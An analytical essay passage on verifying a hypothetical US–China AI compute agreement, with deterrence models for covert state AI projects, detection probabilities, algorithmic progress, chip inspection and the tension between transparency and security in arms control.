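The most specific estimate for a covert AI project comes from the Plan A team. In the comments under *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A*, someone writing for the team estimates a chance of around 10 percent that a covert project would reach AI better than top human experts before 2040 without being detected. The commenter argues that the project would struggle to stay hidden, could hardly use the legal AI systems for its research because monitors would check what people used them for, and would have about one-thirtieth of the computing power that the leading laboratories had before the deal.

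This 10 percent is the chance that a project both escapes detection and succeeds. In the notation used earlier, it is (1 − p)f, where f is the chance that an undetected project succeeds. Very different levels of monitoring could produce it. A 20 percent annual chance of detection leaves 11 percent of projects hidden after ten years, and if nearly all of those succeeded, the result would be about 10 percent. It would also be 10 percent if nobody looked for covert projects and one in ten succeeded.

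These two cases are very different for deterrence, because a state that will never be caught loses nothing by trying. If failure costs nothing, a state complies when (1 − p)fG ≤ pL. With (1 − p)f fixed at 10 percent, this means that the gain can be at most 10p times the loss:

| Chance of timely detection (p) | Chance of success if undetected (f) | Largest gain deterred, as a multiple of the loss |
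|---|---|---|
| 0% | 10% | 0 |
| 20% | 12.5% | 2 |
| 50% | 20% | 5 |
| 80% | 50% | 8 |
| 90% | 100% | 9 |

A state with a p* of 62 percent, whose gain is 1.6 times its loss, would comply if the chance of detection was at least 16 percent. A state with a p* of 86 percent, whose gain is 6.1 times its loss, would comply only if the chance was at least 61 percent. Nothing in the table is enough to deter a state whose gain is ten times its loss, because even a 10 percent chance of success would not deter it.

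The estimate may overstate the danger, because AI at the level of top human experts would not by itself be decisive in 2040. The legal projects in Plan A would have had AI at about that level for several years. The covert project would still have to use its AI to build something stronger without anyone noticing. If only half of such projects managed this, the combined chance would fall to 5 percent, and an 80 percent chance of detection could deter a state even if the gain were up to 16 times the loss.

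The estimate is low mainly because the covert project would be slow. Alexander reports that, by the team's calculations, a state using the hidden 1.5 percent of computing would need more than a decade to gain a decisive advantage. Gan's follower needs at most a year to overtake. The gap is so large because Gan's follower may keep all its computers, while Plan A's covert project has only what it can hide and the legal projects continue to grow. On Plan A's assumptions, monitoring with a low chance of detection each year would have ten years to find the project. One of the scenario's authors adds that covert projects would be much more worrying if the deal began after AI had started to speed up AI research.

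A covert project that needs ten years may also outlast its chips. A reader commenting on the AI Futures Project's announcement of the scenario believes most AI chips break after about five years of use. If so, the project would have to replace its chips while inspectors were tracking every new one. The failure rate would depend on how hard the project used its chips, and nobody in the discussion gives data.

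These numbers come from people who favour the plan, and no other group has published a comparable model. In *Plan A*, a list of suggestions for further work, Larsen (2026) says the team members had different intuitions about covert projects and are still very uncertain. A state considering a breakout might reach a very different estimate from the same evidence.

### Objections and replies

The covert project may be slow only until it gets better algorithms. Hidden chips can do more whenever someone discovers a more efficient way to train AI, and Plan A would make AI research public. If efficiency doubled every year, after five years 500,000 H100-equivalents could do work that would have taken 16 million at the start. The team proposes limiting research on algorithms and improving AI mainly by adding chips, because ideas, unlike chips, spread to covert projects.

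Whether governments could slow algorithmic progress is disputed. One reader commenting on the announcement doubts that regulators could slow it by more than a factor of two. With that slowdown, efficiency would double every two years, and the covert project would need ten years instead of five to reach the equivalent of 16 million. At a 20 percent annual chance of detection, the extra five years raise p from 67 to 89 percent, so even a modest slowdown helps deterrence considerably. According to another comment there, Romeo Dean, who co-wrote the scenario, has conceded that most of the slowdown has to come from regulation and that publishing research would not be enough.

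A sudden breakthrough would be worse. Another reader points out that if the United States and China both knew of a method that needed very little computing, each could run it secretly. The chips might then fit in sites well below the size that satellites can find. The team replies, in part, that people have tried for decades to copy how the brain works without success, which suggests that such breakthroughs are rare. This seems reasonable for any single year, but an agreement that depends on covert projects being slow works only if no breakthrough happens for as long as it lasts.

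Ambiguous evidence is another difficulty. The reader who doubts that regulators could slow algorithms imagines an Indian company whose new model seems subtly smarter, although standard tests don't show it. The company's paper leaves out details of the method, but no government thinks this is worth a diplomatic fight. The American regulator has 200 staff and many other complaints to deal with, and by the time it has questioned its Indian counterpart, European and American companies have copied the method. Months later there are signs that the new models are less trustworthy, and the president has to persuade other leaders to abandon a technique their companies already use.

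A covert data centre would be clearer evidence than a slightly better model, which is a good reason to write rules about chips. Governments would still have to decide how to respond. If monitoring has an 89 percent chance of finding a project over ten years and the government acts on only 70 percent of findings, the chance that a project is both found and acted on, which is what deters, is about 62 percent. In *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, Friedman makes the broader criticism that a scenario meant to test a policy cannot simply assume the political change that the policy needs.

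Friedman also cites the authors' estimate that the agreement has roughly a 48 percent chance of collapsing or becoming seriously impaired within ten years. A covert project needs to stay hidden only until the agreement collapses, because nobody would enforce it after that. Suppose the chance of collapse within ten years is 50 percent, spread evenly over time. If inspectors have a 20 percent chance of detecting a project each year, the risk of collapse lowers their chance of finding it within ten years, while the agreement still works, from 89 percent to 72 percent. After a collapse, the covert project would still have to race against the legal data centres, which would have far more chips and no longer be restricted.

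Cheating might also pay without ever producing a decisive advantage. A country that is behind benefits when the leader slows down, and Alexander expects this to be one reason for China to sign. If it cheats undetected, it continues to enjoy the leader's restraint and also makes some progress of its own. Let h be the value of a project that stays hidden but falls short. The required detection probability becomes

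p ≥ (fG + (1 − f)h)/(fG + (1 − f)h + L).

If the gain from a decisive advantage is ten times the loss from being caught and the chance of success is 10 percent, the required detection probability is 50 percent when falling short gains the state nothing. It rises to 66 percent when falling short brings a gain as large as the loss from being caught. The earlier calculations ignored these smaller gains, so the probabilities they give are too low if cheating brings them.

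Some readers think the required detection probability would be low, because two governments frightened enough to sign an agreement would not want to build dangerous AI. One reader replies that each country could still gain power by going slightly beyond the agreed limit. If both thought AI was very dangerous, they would set a lower limit but still be tempted to exceed it. That reader is right that fear doesn't remove every temptation, but under the payoffs given earlier, enough fear would.

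States could make hidden chips easier to find by building far fewer chips overall. The reader who told the Indian story would prefer to destroy chip factories and much of the existing stock, and thinks espionage would then have more than a 70 percent chance of finding a project with 100,000 hidden chips. A 70 percent chance of detection deters a state whose gain from success would be up to 2.3 times the loss if an undetected project always succeeds, or up to about 12 times if one in five does. But a member of the Plan A team replies that 100,000 hidden chips would be worth more if nobody else had many. Destroying legal chips could therefore raise both the chance of detection and the chance that an undetected project succeeds.

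### When transparency threatens security

States usually can't keep adding inspectors until the detection probability is high enough. Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman argue in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (2020) that monitoring has to reveal enough about a state's weapons to show that it is complying, but not so much that its rival could use the information to threaten its security. When no level of monitoring satisfies both conditions, the states won't reach an agreement, even if both would save money by having one.

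Their cases include Iraq after the Gulf War, competition between the great powers before the Second World War, and the Cold War. In Iraq, inspections thorough enough to prove that the government had disarmed would also have exposed information that helped its enemies attack it. This could also explain why Saddam Hussein obstructed inspectors after he had destroyed nearly all his banned weapons. When a state refuses access, inspectors cannot tell whether it is hiding a violation or protecting itself.

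Monitoring AI could create the same problem in several ways. A registry of data centres would give a rival a list of targets for sabotage or missiles. Watching a training run might reveal the methods behind it. Searching for hidden chips is the most sensitive, because inspectors who could visit any suspicious building would sometimes have to enter military bases or intelligence offices that have nothing to do with AI. A state could exempt these places from inspection, but it could then put its covert project there.

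In Gan's example, each country gains 1.5 from the agreement, but monitoring takes 0.86 of that at the start of the pause, leaving only 0.64 to cover every security risk from letting the rival in. Cheaper monitoring would leave more, but a government that feared exposing its submarines' locations or its best algorithms might put the risk above 1.5, and then even free inspections would not make the agreement worthwhile.

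Researchers are working on devices that would confirm what kind of computation a chip had performed without revealing the model or the data. These could make inspecting declared data centres much less sensitive. They would not reveal undeclared sites, however, and a government would have to trust that its rival had not built a way to spy into the devices.

The AI Futures Project's scenario *AI 2040* accepts the vulnerability and makes it part of the penalty for cheating, since each side could destroy the other's legal computers. This "mutually assured compute destruction" could work if both countries were about equally exposed. A country that depended more on its data centres, or was worse at protecting them, would have good reason to refuse the inspections the other side needed.
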